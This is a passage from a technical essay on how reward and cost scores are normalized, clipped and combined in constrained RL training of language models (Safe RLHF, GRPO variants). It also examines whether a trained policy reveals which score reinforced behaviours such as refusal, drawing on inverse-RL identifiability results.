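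$$\frac{S - \mathrm{mean}(S)}{\sigma_S} = \frac{\lambda_R\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\,Z_R - \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k\sigma_k}{\sigma_S}\,Z_{C_k}$$

Normalizing the combined score multiplies each weight by the standard deviation of its own score and divides it by the standard deviation of the total, $\sigma_S$. Suppose reward and cost are independent, with weights of 0.5 each and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Then $\sigma_S = 0.5\sqrt{1 + 0.01} \approx 0.502$, and the effective weights are about 0.995 and 0.0995. The reward counts ten times as much as the cost, although the developer weighted them equally. Raising the cost weight to 0.9 and lowering the reward weight to 0.1 changes the effective weights to about 0.74 for reward and 0.67 for cost, so the reward still counts for slightly more.

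The distortion can also occur in the opposite direction. If every response in a group earns the same reward, $\sigma_R$ is zero and $\sigma_S$ equals $\lambda_C\sigma_C$. The cost's effective weight is then 1, so a multiplier of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 0.9.

The table uses the serial-killer question as an example. It shows the refusal's advantage under three rules for a group of two complete answers and two refusals. The first and last columns are divided by $1+\lambda$ to make the columns comparable.

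| λ | Subtract the averages only | Add the scores, then normalize | Normalize each score, then add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.33 | −1 | −0.33 |
| 0.6 | −0.13 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.06 | +1 | −0.18 |
| 1 | 0.50 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.33 | +1 | 0.33 |

Adding the scores before normalizing gives the refusal the full penalty when λ is below 2/3 and the full reward when λ is above 2/3. Normalizing each score first makes the response to λ gradual, but it also moves the turning point from 2/3 to 1, because normalizing removes the spreads of 2 and 3.

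Constrained GRPO normalizes reward and cost separately within each group before combining them. Girgis and colleagues point out that this doesn't exactly preserve the original constrained problem. The spreads of reward and cost differ from group to group, so the same λ trades helpfulness against harm at a different rate for each prompt, and λ no longer measures how much helpfulness makes up for one unit of cost. Training can still meet an average limit, because λ keeps rising until the cost is low enough.

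MO-GRPO, an earlier method by Ichihara and colleagues (2025), also evens out the influence of rewards with different variances. According to Girgis and colleagues, it was meant to stop the policy from exploiting one reward at the expense of the others, and it used fixed weights rather than adjusting them to meet a limit.

### Testing Constrained GRPO

Girgis and colleagues first used a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping on lava or running down its battery. Each type of violation had a limit of 1%. When they added the scores before normalizing, the agent soon avoided both violations almost completely, even though the multipliers stayed small, and learning varied more between the five runs. When they normalized first, the agent let violations rise towards the limit and learned more reliably. In a separate test with fixed weights, adding first made the agent avoid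 nearly all lava even at a weight of 0.01. This may be because cost gets its full effective weight, whatever the multiplier, in groups where every attempt earned the same reward.

They then trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan routes for a car. The limits allowed at most 1% of routes to cause a collision, leave the drivable area or go in the wrong direction. Normalizing first raised the overall driving score from 0.743 to 0.774 on real scenes and from 0.436 to 0.516 on harder synthetic scenes. The share of routes that stayed in the drivable area on real scenes rose from 88.7% to 92.8%, still well short of the 99% target. PPO with a multiplier and a learned critic had a lower overall score than normalizing first on real scenes (0.737) but a higher one on synthetic scenes (0.536).

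The language experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward favored short answers, with limits on wrong answers and badly formatted ones. The table shows the share of correct answers by model size.

| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a multiplier and a critic | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% |
| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| Constrained GRPO, scores added first | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
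| Constrained GRPO, scores normalized first | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% |

The two versions of Constrained GRPO differ only in where they merge the scores, so they provide the cleanest evidence in the comparison. At 7 billion parameters, their accuracy differs by nearly 16 points. Part of this gap reflects a different balance between correctness and brevity, because the more accurate version also wrote longer answers, averaging 257 tokens rather than 120. Its multipliers were evidently more effective at preventing the policy from becoming less accurate in exchange for shorter answers.

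### When a nearly mastered score adds noise

Dividing by the spread can also amplify noise. Once nearly every response does well on a reward, the remaining differences may be mostly chance, but GDPO enlarges them to the same size as real differences. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses in which fluctuations of 0.05 in a nearly mastered reward become advantages of 1.41. The best response on the reward that the policy is still learning gets an advantage of 1.73, and the noise is enough to reverse the order of two responses.

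SAW weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation over the batch divided by the mean, so a reward that is high for almost every response gets little weight. In tests on tool calling, this raised GDPO's accuracy from 33.82% to 34.02% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 35.58% to 36.62% for a 3-billion-parameter one. Plain GRPO scored 36.27% on the larger model, better than GDPO without the weighting. These differences are small, and the accuracies are averages over repeated evaluations.

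The coefficient of variation depends on whether the same information is scored as a reward or a cost. Suppose 98% of responses are harmless. If harmlessness is a reward of 0 or 1, the mean is 0.98, the standard deviation is 0.14 and the coefficient is about 0.14. If harm is a cost of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is the same but the mean is 0.02, so the coefficient is 7. SAW would give harm almost no weight in the first case and most of the weight in the second.

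Saturation-aware reweighting, the method proposed in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measures directly how close each reward is to its maximum. If $s_k$ is the average reward as a fraction of its possible range, the weight becomes

$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{g}$$

where the exponent $g$ sets how strongly the method discounts a nearly mastered reward. (The paper writes it as γ.) With $g = 0$ the method is the same as GDPO.

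This can change which responses training reinforces. Suppose a response has an advantage of +1.5 for format and −1 for correctness, with equal weights, and the average rewards are 90% and 50% of their maximum. GDPO reinforces the response, because 1.5 − 1 is positive. The new weights reverse the sign once $g$ exceeds

$$\frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln(0.5/0.1)} \approx 0.25$$

At $g = 0.75$, the combined advantage is about −0.33. The correctness advantage is the same as before, but it now determines the direction of the update.

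The paper also compares the method with several alternatives on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, using rewards for correctness and short answers. The alternatives include DVAO, which adjusts the weights according to each reward's variance, and GD²PO, which is designed to reduce conflicts between the separate advantages.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
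| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GD²PO | 39.5% | 478 |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 508 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| Saturation-aware reweighting | 49.9% | 856 |

GDPO clearly beats GRPO here, and its answers are shorter. Its lead over SAW is less certain because each method had only two or three training runs, and results varied by about 2 points between runs.

None of these tests involved harm, and reducing the weight on a goal the model almost always meets is riskier when that goal is safety. At 98% harmless responses and $g = 0.75$, harmlessness would keep only about 5% of its weight. The weight would recover if harmful responses became common again, but the method doesn't enforce a limit on them.

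### Adjusting for correlation

A developer can also keep the summed score and change only the number it is divided by. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the variance of a sum includes the covariance of every pair of rewards. GRPO therefore already makes smaller updates when the rewards rise and fall together, but a reward with a large scale dominates the calculation. In the paper's example with three rewards, one accounts for 91% of the total.

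CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations $\rho_{kl}$, which don't depend on scale:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{\sum_k \big(r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k,l}\rho_{kl}} + \epsilon}$$

Here ϵ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The divisor is about 1.41 for two independent rewards and 2 for two perfectly correlated ones. All the responses in a group share this divisor, so the group's update has the same direction as under GRPO and differs only in size. In the serial-killer example, the turning point would stay at λ = 2/3.

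Because that example has only two kinds of response, helpfulness and harmlessness are perfectly opposed, so their correlation is −1 and the correlations add up to zero. The formula then divides by only ϵ, which makes the advantage enormous at any λ other than 2/3 unless something else in the training code limits it. Larger and more varied groups would rarely be so extreme.

On code generation with seven rewards, CorrGRPO solved more problems on average than GRPO or GDPO at all four model sizes. With the 7-billion-parameter model, CorrGRPO averaged 51.5% over four tests, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO. GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other at the three smaller sizes, so separate normalization doesn't always help, even with many rewards on different scales.

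Hu and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained agents to complete a user's task while resisting malicious instructions hidden in data their tools return. An agent can resist every attack by doing nothing, so the two rewards can conflict. On Agent Security Bench, which they didn't use for training, a 7-billion-parameter model's score for usefulness and security together rose from 31.4% with GRPO to 47.9% with CorrGRPO. They didn't include GDPO in this test.

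### Clipping reward and cost separately

PPO's clipping is another nonlinear step. It switches off the update for a token whose probability has already moved far enough in the direction its advantage favors. A method that clips reward and cost separately needs to define that direction for each.

The loss that Dai and colleagues give for Safe RLHF takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms for both scores, then subtracts λ times the cost term. In the form that training maximizes, it is

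$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A^R_t,\ \bar\rho_t\hat A^R_t\big) - \lambda\,\min\big(\rho_t\hat A^C_t,\ \bar\rho_t\hat A^C_t\big)\Big]$$

where $\bar\rho_t$ is the ratio $\rho_t$ clipped to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. The minimum is the cautious choice for a reward, because it never credits the policy with more than the clipped gain. After the minus sign it has the opposite effect.

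Training should make a token with a positive cost advantage less likely. If the token's ratio falls to 0.7, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the cost term keeps lowering the token's probability even though the ratio is already below the limit of 0.8. If the ratio instead rises to 1.3, the minimum selects the clipped term, which is flat, so the cost term does nothing to reduce the probability of a harmful token that has become more likely. Using a maximum for the cost would correct both problems.

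The first token of the complete answer has an advantage of 2 for helpfulness and 3 for cost, so at λ = 1 its combined advantage is −0.5. The rules differ in how strongly they push the token's probability up or down, as the table shows for ε = 0.2.

| Rule | Ratio 0.7 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip the combined advantage | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Clip separately, minimum for both | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
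| Clip separately, maximum for cost | +1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Clipping the combined advantage stops pushing the token's probability down once the token is 20% less likely, as PPO is designed to do. If the reward and cost terms both use a minimum, the downward push stops only when the token has become 20% more likely. Even with the corrected rule, separate clipping differs from PPO. At a probability ratio of 0.7, the cost term no longer contributes a gradient but the reward term still does, so training pushes the probability back up.

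The three rules differ only if the developer takes several steps on each batch. A program can also merge the two advantages and then clip once, even if the method's published formula differs. Anyone reproducing Safe RLHF should therefore check the loss function in the code they run, and shouldn't infer from the published formula how the Beaver models were trained.

### Projecting conflicting gradients

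Gradient projection, which Fang and colleagues use in ORPG, needs separate advantages for a different reason. A developer who has only the combined gradient can't recover the separate reward and cost gradients from it.

Write $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the helpfulness and harmlessness gradients. If they conflict, $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is negative, and the sum after projection is

$$\Big(1 + \frac{|g_1\cdot g_2|}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2}\Big)g_1 + \Big(1 + \frac{|g_1\cdot g_2|}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\Big)g_2$$

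The smaller gradient always gets the larger weight. Because the weights depend on the gradients, no fixed λ would reproduce the update across batches.

If the gradients are exactly opposed, nothing remains after the projection. This happens with the serial-killer question when only the two example responses are possible, because anything that makes the refusal more likely makes the complete answer less likely. In Safe RLHF, λ determines which response becomes more likely, while a pure projection doesn't change the policy. In a real batch, other prompts would contribute gradients that aren't exactly opposed.

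Projection also takes more computation. He and colleagues note that methods based on separate gradients need several additional forward and backward passes at each step, which require a lot of computation for a language model. When they added a gradient-based way of setting the weights to GDPO, accuracy on tool calling was 33.93% for the smaller model and 36.43% for the larger one. SAW, which needs only averages and standard deviations, scored within 0.2 points of these results on both models.

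### Trade-offs that still cancel

Normalizing each reward separately distinguishes some responses that have the same total reward, but the policy still receives one number. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, prove that when GRPO adds the rewards first, all reward combinations with the same total get the same advantage, provided the other responses in the group stay the same. They trained models to write image captions, with rewards for accuracy, coverage and style, and found that separate normalization worked better. Separate normalization also creates new ties, because different sets of normalized scores can have the same sum.

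With equal weights, GDPO and GRPO both give every response an advantage of zero in an example from Liu and colleagues that is meant to show GDPO preserving a difference. Three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are zero. The two rewards have the same spread and opposite deviations from their means, so their normalized values also cancel in GDPO.

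The same thing happens when one of two responses is more helpful and the other is more harmless. With only two responses, normalization scales every difference to the same size. The more helpful response gets +0.71 for helpfulness and −0.71 for harmlessness, and the other gets the reverse. With equal weights, GDPO gives both an advantage of zero, even if one is only slightly more helpful and the other is far more harmless.

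## The argument that separation alone leaves no trace

Keeping the reward and cost critics separate doesn't by itself leave a record in the trained policy of which score reinforced a behaviour. The policy changes only in response to the combined advantage, and many different pairs of helpfulness and cost advantages combine into the same number. Some training methods are exceptions because they let the separate scores reach the policy by another route. An observer with more than one policy can also sometimes work out the separate scores.

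### What counts as a trace

The history of a training run consists of its prompts, responses, scores, advantages and values of the multiplier λ. This history determines which score was responsible for a behaviour such as refusing the serial-killer question. The helpfulness total is the sum of the helpfulness advantages for every refusal of that question the policy wrote during training, each multiplied by its weight in the update. The cost total is calculated the same way, with a lower cost counted as favoring the refusal. A score reinforced refusing if its total is positive and suppressed it if its total is negative.

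Write $h$ for a history, $g(h)$ for this answer and $f(h)$ for whatever an observer has after training. The observer's material contains a trace if

$$f(h_1) = f(h_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(h_1) = g(h_2)$$

for all the histories that could have occurred. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the same kind of condition to decide whether a source of data contains enough information about a reward function. They also prove that anything computed from an object inherits its ambiguity. So if two histories produce the same weights, no probe or other interpretability tool applied to those weights can tell the histories apart.

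A weaker kind of trace would only make one training history more likely than the other. If both histories produce identical weights, even this trace is absent, because seeing the weights doesn't change how likely each history is.

How much an observer can learn depends on what they have besides the policy:

| What the observer has | What it shows about a refusal |
|---|---|
| The policy | How likely the refusal is now |
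| The policy and the reference model | How much training changed its probability |
| Also the reward and cost models | How each model scores it |
| Also several checkpoints | When its probability changed |
| Also the training logs | Which advantages it received at each update, if the developer recorded them |

Score models and logs may show whether the reward and cost critics were separate, but they are records outside the policy, so they aren't a trace in the policy itself.

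Separate critics can change what the policy learns, for example when λ moves faster than a single critic can adapt, but a difference in the policy is not the same as a trace of the critics. Suppose the single critic's errors leave a model that refuses less often. Someone who receives that model sees only a lower refusal rate, which a smaller λ could also have produced. They also can't tell from the model whether the reward score or the cost score was responsible for the refusals that remain.

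### The argument

The argument assumes that training changes the policy only through the gradient of its loss, and that the per-objective advantages enter this loss only through the combined advantage. Both assumptions hold for Safe RLHF if the program clips the update only after combining the advantages. At λ = 1, the combined advantage is half the difference between the helpfulness and cost advantages, so a value of 0.5 could come from helpfulness and cost advantages of −2 and −3, 2 and 1, or 1 and 0. The policy update is the same in each case.

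Suppose two runs have the same starting weights, prompts, random seeds and combined advantages. At the first step, both policies generate the same responses. Because the combined advantages match, so do the losses, gradients and updated weights. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the runs end with the same policy, apart from rounding differences in the hardware. The critics' weights can differ throughout, because they never become part of the policy.

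This holds for any definition of responsibility that depends on the split between reward and cost. A broader definition might also count how updates on other prompts affected the refusal, but two runs could differ in those effects and still produce the same policy.

### Twin runs

It's easy to construct such a pair of runs when λ is fixed. Add any quantity $q(x,y)$ to the cost of each response and $\lambda q(x,y)$ to its reward:

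$$(R + \lambda q) - \lambda(C + q) = R - \lambda C$$

The table does this for the serial-killer question at λ = 1, with $q = -4$ for the complete answer and $q = 4$ for the refusal. Run A uses the scores from the earlier examples.

| | Helpfulness | Cost | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, complete answer | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Run A, refusal | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| Run B, complete answer | −1 | −1 | 0 |
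| Run B, refusal | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In run A, harmlessness reinforces the refusal and helpfulness suppresses it. In run B, the effects are reversed because the refusal scores as both more helpful and more harmful. If the policy refuses half the time, the refusal's first token has advantages of −2 for helpfulness and −3 for cost in run A, and 2 and 1, respectively, in run B. Both pairs combine to 0.5.

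Learned critics produce exactly matching combined advantages only if they are accurate or their errors happen to combine in the same way. A method that subtracts the group average instead of training critics has no such errors, so its twin runs match exactly.

Anyone shown the trained model would guess that its training resembled run A, since few people would rate a refusal as the more harmful response. The guess is probably right, but it relies on knowing how people judge help and harm, and it would be just as reasonable for a model trained with a single critic. This kind of guess is less useful when a behavior has two plausible explanations. For example, a short answer to a medical question might result from a helpfulness model that favors brevity or a cost model that penalizes detailed advice.

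### How the separate scores can reach the policy

The premise about the loss fails if the critics are value heads on the policy's own network. Their regression loss then changes the shared weights as well. Up to a constant factor, its gradient is

$$(V_R - R)\,\nabla_\theta V_R + (V_C - C)\,\nabla_\theta V_C$$

For the finished refusal, training teaches the shared network to predict −1 and −3 in run A but 3 and 1 in run B. The two policies can therefore end up with different weights, even if the developer removes the value heads before release. An observer might find internal features that predict one of the scores, but these would show only what the network had learned to predict, not which score made refusals more likely. A developer can restore the premise by blocking the value loss from changing the shared network. Safe RLHF avoids the problem because its critics are separate models.

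Clipping reward and cost separately also breaks the premise. Suppose the refusal's first token has become 30% more likely since it was sampled, and the clipping range is 0.2. Under the loss published for Safe RLHF, the token still gets an upward push of 0.5 in run A, but none in run B, where both terms are now flat. The two runs stay identical only if the developer takes a single step on each batch. Projecting conflicting gradients has a similar effect, because the update depends on the separate helpfulness and harmlessness gradients.

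When each score is normalized separately, the policy still receives only a combined advantage, but equal totals are no longer enough to construct the twins. For a group of two complete answers and two refusals, separate normalization gives each refusal a combined advantage of 0 in both run A and run B. In another run, each complete answer has a helpfulness score of 0, each refusal has a score of 2, and all four have a cost of 0. The totals are the same as before, but each refusal's combined advantage is 0.5.

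The scores can also influence which data the policy sees. At the start of each round, Dai and colleagues adjusted the mix of four kinds of prompts: those unrelated to safety, safety prompts the model already handled well, safety prompts it still failed, and prompts from red-teaming. A different standard of harm would have led to different prompts. The resulting policy might refuse most reliably on the topics that red-teamers had tried, which would suggest that someone had selected prompts based on harm. The score models can also affect the policy if developers use them to choose the final checkpoint. Neither practice requires separate critics, because a developer who trained on a single overall score could select prompts and checkpoints in the same way.

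### Twins with a moving multiplier

Safe RLHF's multiplier λ also poses a problem for the twin runs. As the policy learns to refuse, the average cost falls towards −3 in run A and rises towards 1 in run B. With a cost limit of zero, λ would fall in run A and rise in run B, and the combined advantages would no longer match.

A different choice of scores solves this if the twin has its own multiplier. As long as λ is at least 1, a run C can use

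$$R' = \frac{R-C}{2}, \qquad C' = \frac{R+3C}{2}, \qquad \lambda' = \frac{\lambda-1}{\lambda+3}$$

and its combined score $(R' - \lambda' C')/(1+\lambda')$ equals $(R-\lambda C)/(1+\lambda)$ for every λ. In run C the complete answer has a helpfulness score of 0 and a cost of 6, and the refusal has a helpfulness score of 1 and a cost of −5. If λ rises from 1 to 3 in run A, it rises from 0 to 1/3 in run C. The refusal's combined score goes from 1 to 2 in both runs, and the complete answer's goes from 0 to −1.5.

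Helpfulness suppresses the refusal in run A and reinforces it in run C, even though the two runs have the same policy after every update. The developer of run C would have to set the multiplier by hand, since Safe RLHF's update rule would rarely produce exactly these values. So a moving multiplier makes exactly matching runs less likely to arise by accident, but still possible.

### The ideal policy at a fixed multiplier

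If training reached the best possible policy, an observer could calculate what the change from the reference model reveals about the two scores. Fix λ and write $S = (R-\lambda C)/(1+\lambda)$ for the combined score. With the KL penalty split evenly between reward and cost, the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[S] - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Now define a candidate policy that reweights the reference model by the exponential of the score:

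$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(S(x,y)/(\beta/2)\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. For a single prompt, substituting this definition turns the objective into

$$\tfrac{\beta}{2}\Big(\log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)\Big)$$

The policy affects only the KL term, which is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. The log-ratio of the ideal policy is therefore

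$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y)}{(1+\lambda)\,\beta/2} - \log Z(x)$$

Li and colleagues give the same kind of formula for any number of rewards and constraints. The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when an observer compares two of them. This leaves one number per pair, which depends on the differences in helpfulness, $\Delta R$, and cost, $\Delta C$.

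The table shows two such pairs with β = 0.1. In the first, one response is clearly more helpful than the other but more harmful. In the second, one response is slightly more helpful and less harmful than the other.

| ΔR | ΔC | Difference in log-ratio at λ = 1 | Difference in log-ratio at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | −2.5 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 5 | 5.5 |

At λ = 1, training multiplies the odds of the more helpful response by $e^5$, or about 148, in both cases. Someone with only this policy and the reference model can't tell whether the response gained despite its cost or partly because of it. At λ = 3, the odds fall by a factor of 12 in one case and rise by a factor of 245 in the other. The distinction would matter to a developer predicting the effect of a stricter harm limit.

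### What two policies can reveal

Two ideal policies trained on the same scores at different, known multipliers are enough to separate reward from cost. Write $\Delta\ell$ for the difference in log-ratio. Each policy gives one equation:

$$\Delta R - \lambda\,\Delta C = (1+\lambda)\,\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\Delta\ell$$

For the pair with differences of 5 and −2.5, the right-hand sides are 0.5 at λ = 1 and −0.5 at λ = 3. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $2\Delta C = 1$, so $\Delta C = 0.5$ and $\Delta R = 1$. The same calculation for the other pair gives −0.3 and 0.2.

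One policy isn't enough to recover both reward and cost. For a prompt with $m$ possible responses, a policy and its reference model provide $m-1$ independent differences in log-ratio, but reward and cost together have $2(m-1)$ unknown differences. A second policy trained with a different multiplier provides the other $m-1$.

The multipliers have to be far enough apart. An error of 0.1 in the log-ratio difference at λ = 1 changes the calculated $\Delta C$ by only 0.005 if the other policy was trained at λ = 3, but by 0.1 if it was trained at λ = 1.1. A wrong value of β matters less, because doubling it doubles both calculated differences but leaves their signs unchanged. The observer can still tell which response each score favored.

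The observer must also know the multipliers. Runs A and C produce the same policies at every stage, and someone who assumed the wrong multipliers would conclude that helpfulness had reinforced the refusal when it had actually suppressed it.

An observer with one ideal policy and the actual score models can recover λ by fitting the log-ratio differences to $\Delta R$ and $\Delta C$ over many pairs of responses. With β = 0.1, the coefficients should be 10 and −10 at λ = 1, or 5 and −15 at λ = 3. The ratio of their magnitudes gives λ, and the sum of their magnitudes is always 2/β. A good fit doesn't prove that these models supplied the training signal, because the score models from run B would fit the same policy equally well.

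### How far real training is from the ideal

At λ = 1, the complete answer to the serial-killer question has a combined score 1 lower than the refusal's. With β = 0.1, the formula therefore gives a log-ratio difference of −20. If the reference model refused half the time, the ideal policy would choose the refusal nearly 500 million times as often as the complete answer. A trained policy that refused 95% of the time would have a difference of only −2.94. An observer who treated this policy as ideal would correctly infer that the combined score favored the refusal, but would underestimate the gap between the scores by a factor of almost seven.

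If training had moved the policy the same fraction of the way to the ideal for every pair of responses, the calculation with two policies would at least give the right signs. But that fraction may vary, because prompts differ in how often they appear and how quickly the policy learns from them. Training may also oscillate instead of settling at the best policy for the final λ, a problem Li and colleagues set out to solve.

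The Beaver models complicate matters further, because Dai and colleagues replaced the reference model in each round. Alpaca-7B was the reference for the first round, and the model from each round became the reference for the next. Even if every round had reached its ideal policy at a fixed multiplier, the total change from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3 would be

$$\log\frac{\pi_3(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{R_k(x,y)-\lambda_k C_k(x,y)}{(1+\lambda_k)\,\beta/2} + \text{a term for the prompt}$$

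Someone with only the first and last models sees the sum of three trade-offs. Someone with all three Beaver models can separate the rounds, but still doesn't have two policies trained on the same scores, because the team trained new reward and cost models for each round. The log-ratio is also affected by the loss for imitating example answers, which isn't part of the formula.

### What behaviour reveals about a reward

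Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the study of how to infer a reward function from behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, analyse an agent that maximizes its reward plus a bonus for randomness, with weight β. They show that for any function $v$ of the agent's situation, the reward

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\big]$$

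makes $\pi$ the best policy, where $s'$ is the situation that follows action $a$. A task with 10 situations and 3 actions has 30 unknown rewards. The policy provides only 20 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation add up to one. One free number therefore remains for each situation.

In text generation, the situation is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and each new token fully determines the next situation. With no discount, the $v$ terms cancel from token to token over a finished response, leaving one free number per prompt. That number corresponds to the $\log Z(x)$ term in the ideal policy, where the log-ratio replaces the log-probability because the penalty is measured from a reference model. Cao and colleagues find the same ambiguity in tasks of limited length, which are closer to text generation than the endless tasks that are their main case.

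This ambiguity doesn't matter when comparing responses to the same prompt. But the theorem concerns a single reward, so applying it to a policy trained on separate helpfulness and cost scores recovers at best their combination, not how it divides between the two.

Cao and colleagues also show that a second policy can help. If two agents have the same reward but discount the future differently, or if their actions have sufficiently different effects, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the reward cannot be identified if adjustments of the $v$ kind, made separately in each environment, could turn the true reward into the same wrong one. Varying the multiplier similarly helps identify reward and cost. Cao and colleagues add that small errors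 in the estimated policies can grow large if the equations are nearly redundant, as they are when two multipliers are close.

Skalse and colleagues find the same ambiguity by a different method and prove that combining two sources of data always reduces ambiguity if each distinguishes some rewards that the other doesn't. Policies trained at λ = 1 and λ = 3 meet this condition. The proofs assume unlimited data and a correct model of how the behaviour came about, and Skalse and colleagues note that real data is unlikely to fit such a model perfectly.

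Someone with a language model's weights can calculate the probability of any response directly, so the amount of data isn't the main obstacle to inferring the reward. Someone who can only collect responses has to estimate these probabilities. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how errors in the estimated policy affect the inferred reward.

### What behaviour reveals about a limit

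The closest theoretical result to Safe RLHF is in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They consider an agent that maximizes a reward while keeping its average cost within a limit. Under standard conditions, the agent's best policy would also be optimal with no limit if a multiplier times the cost were subtracted from the reward. Behaviour alone therefore can't show whether the agent was obeying a limit or had a different reward.

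The paper's example has two actions with rewards of 0 and 2, and a limit that allows the better action at most 75% of the time. The agent would choose that action 88% of the time without the limit, so the limit reduces this to exactly 75%. An observer who ignores the limit infers that the rewards differ by ln 3, or about 1.10, instead of 2. Knowing the limit doesn't reveal the true difference either, because a difference of 2, 5 or 100 would produce the same behaviour, with multipliers of about 0.9, 3.9 and 98.9. The observer learns only that the difference is at least 1.10.

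Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the same loss of information can occur whenever a limit actually restricts the agent. They also give a condition under which the exact reward can be recovered, which requires outside knowledge of what the reward can depend on. Roughly, no difference between two candidate rewards may look like a cost or an adjustment of the $v$ kind. For instance, an observer could separate helpfulness from cost if helpfulness depended only on a response's accuracy and cost only on whether the response named a weapon. Learned reward and cost models read the same text and can respond to any part of it, so usually no such restriction holds.

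A related field tries to infer constraints instead of rewards. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) starts from a known reward and a model of the environment, then looks for the constraints that best explain the behaviour. One of its tests used recordings of people walking around an obstacle. An observer who knows where people would otherwise have gone can tell from the detour what they were avoiding. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that methods in this field generally assume a known reward because different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same behaviour.

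*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) treats constraint inference as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The two problems are equivalent for a broad class of constraint functions when the reward is known, according to Hugessen's post about the work, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*. The simpler method performed as well as or better than earlier ones on simulated control tasks. This supports the argument that separation alone leaves no trace, because a method that infers a constraint as part of a reward does not need a separate signal in the behaviour that marks it as a constraint.

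For a language model, the corresponding observer would have the policy, the reference model and the reward model, but not the cost model. If training had maximized $R - \lambda C$ with a KL penalty of known weight β, the ideal policy would satisfy

$$\lambda\,\Delta C = \Delta R - \beta\,\Delta\ell$$

The observer could then tell which of two responses had the higher cost without knowing λ, although not by how much. Safe RLHF divides the scores by $1+\lambda$ but not the penalty, so the equation becomes

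$$\lambda\,\Delta C = \Delta R - (1+\lambda)\,\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\Delta\ell$$

With β = 0.1, a helpfulness difference of 1 and a log-ratio difference of 5, the cost difference is 0.5 if the multiplier λ was 1, zero if it was 3, and −0.1 if it was 5. Even with the right reward model, the observer can't tell whether the cost score counted for or against the response without knowing λ.

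## What experiments have recovered from trained models

Researchers have recovered what behaviour or subject matter fine-tuning added to a language model, and roughly which responses the total training score favoured. None of the experiments below trained a policy on separate reward and cost scores and then tested whether anyone could tell which score had reinforced a behaviour. Some found separate internal signals for harm and refusal, but a model can have both without having been trained with a cost model.

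### Reading the reward from a model's activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes at each layer as it reads a text, and a probe is a small model that predicts something from them. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) used probes to look for the feedback a model had received in training. They had the original model, the fine-tuned model and the true reward, so they could check their results.

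In one test, researchers used PPO to train three small models, of 70 to 160 million parameters, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward was the sum of the words' ratings on a public list, where people had scored words from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive). The researchers then used probes to try to recover these ratings from the five layers that training had changed most.

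The probes recovered little of the ranking. The best result was a Kendall correlation of 0.093, meaning the probe put about 55% of word pairs in the right order (ignoring ties). An untrained probe scored −0.037. The trained probes were better at telling positive words from negative ones, placing 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative words on the correct side of zero.

In another test, Marks and colleagues used DPO to train four models of up to 2 billion parameters, once on data that favored helpful and harmless responses and once on data that favored toxic ones. Probes were at least 99.8% accurate at distinguishing text the training favored from text it disfavored.

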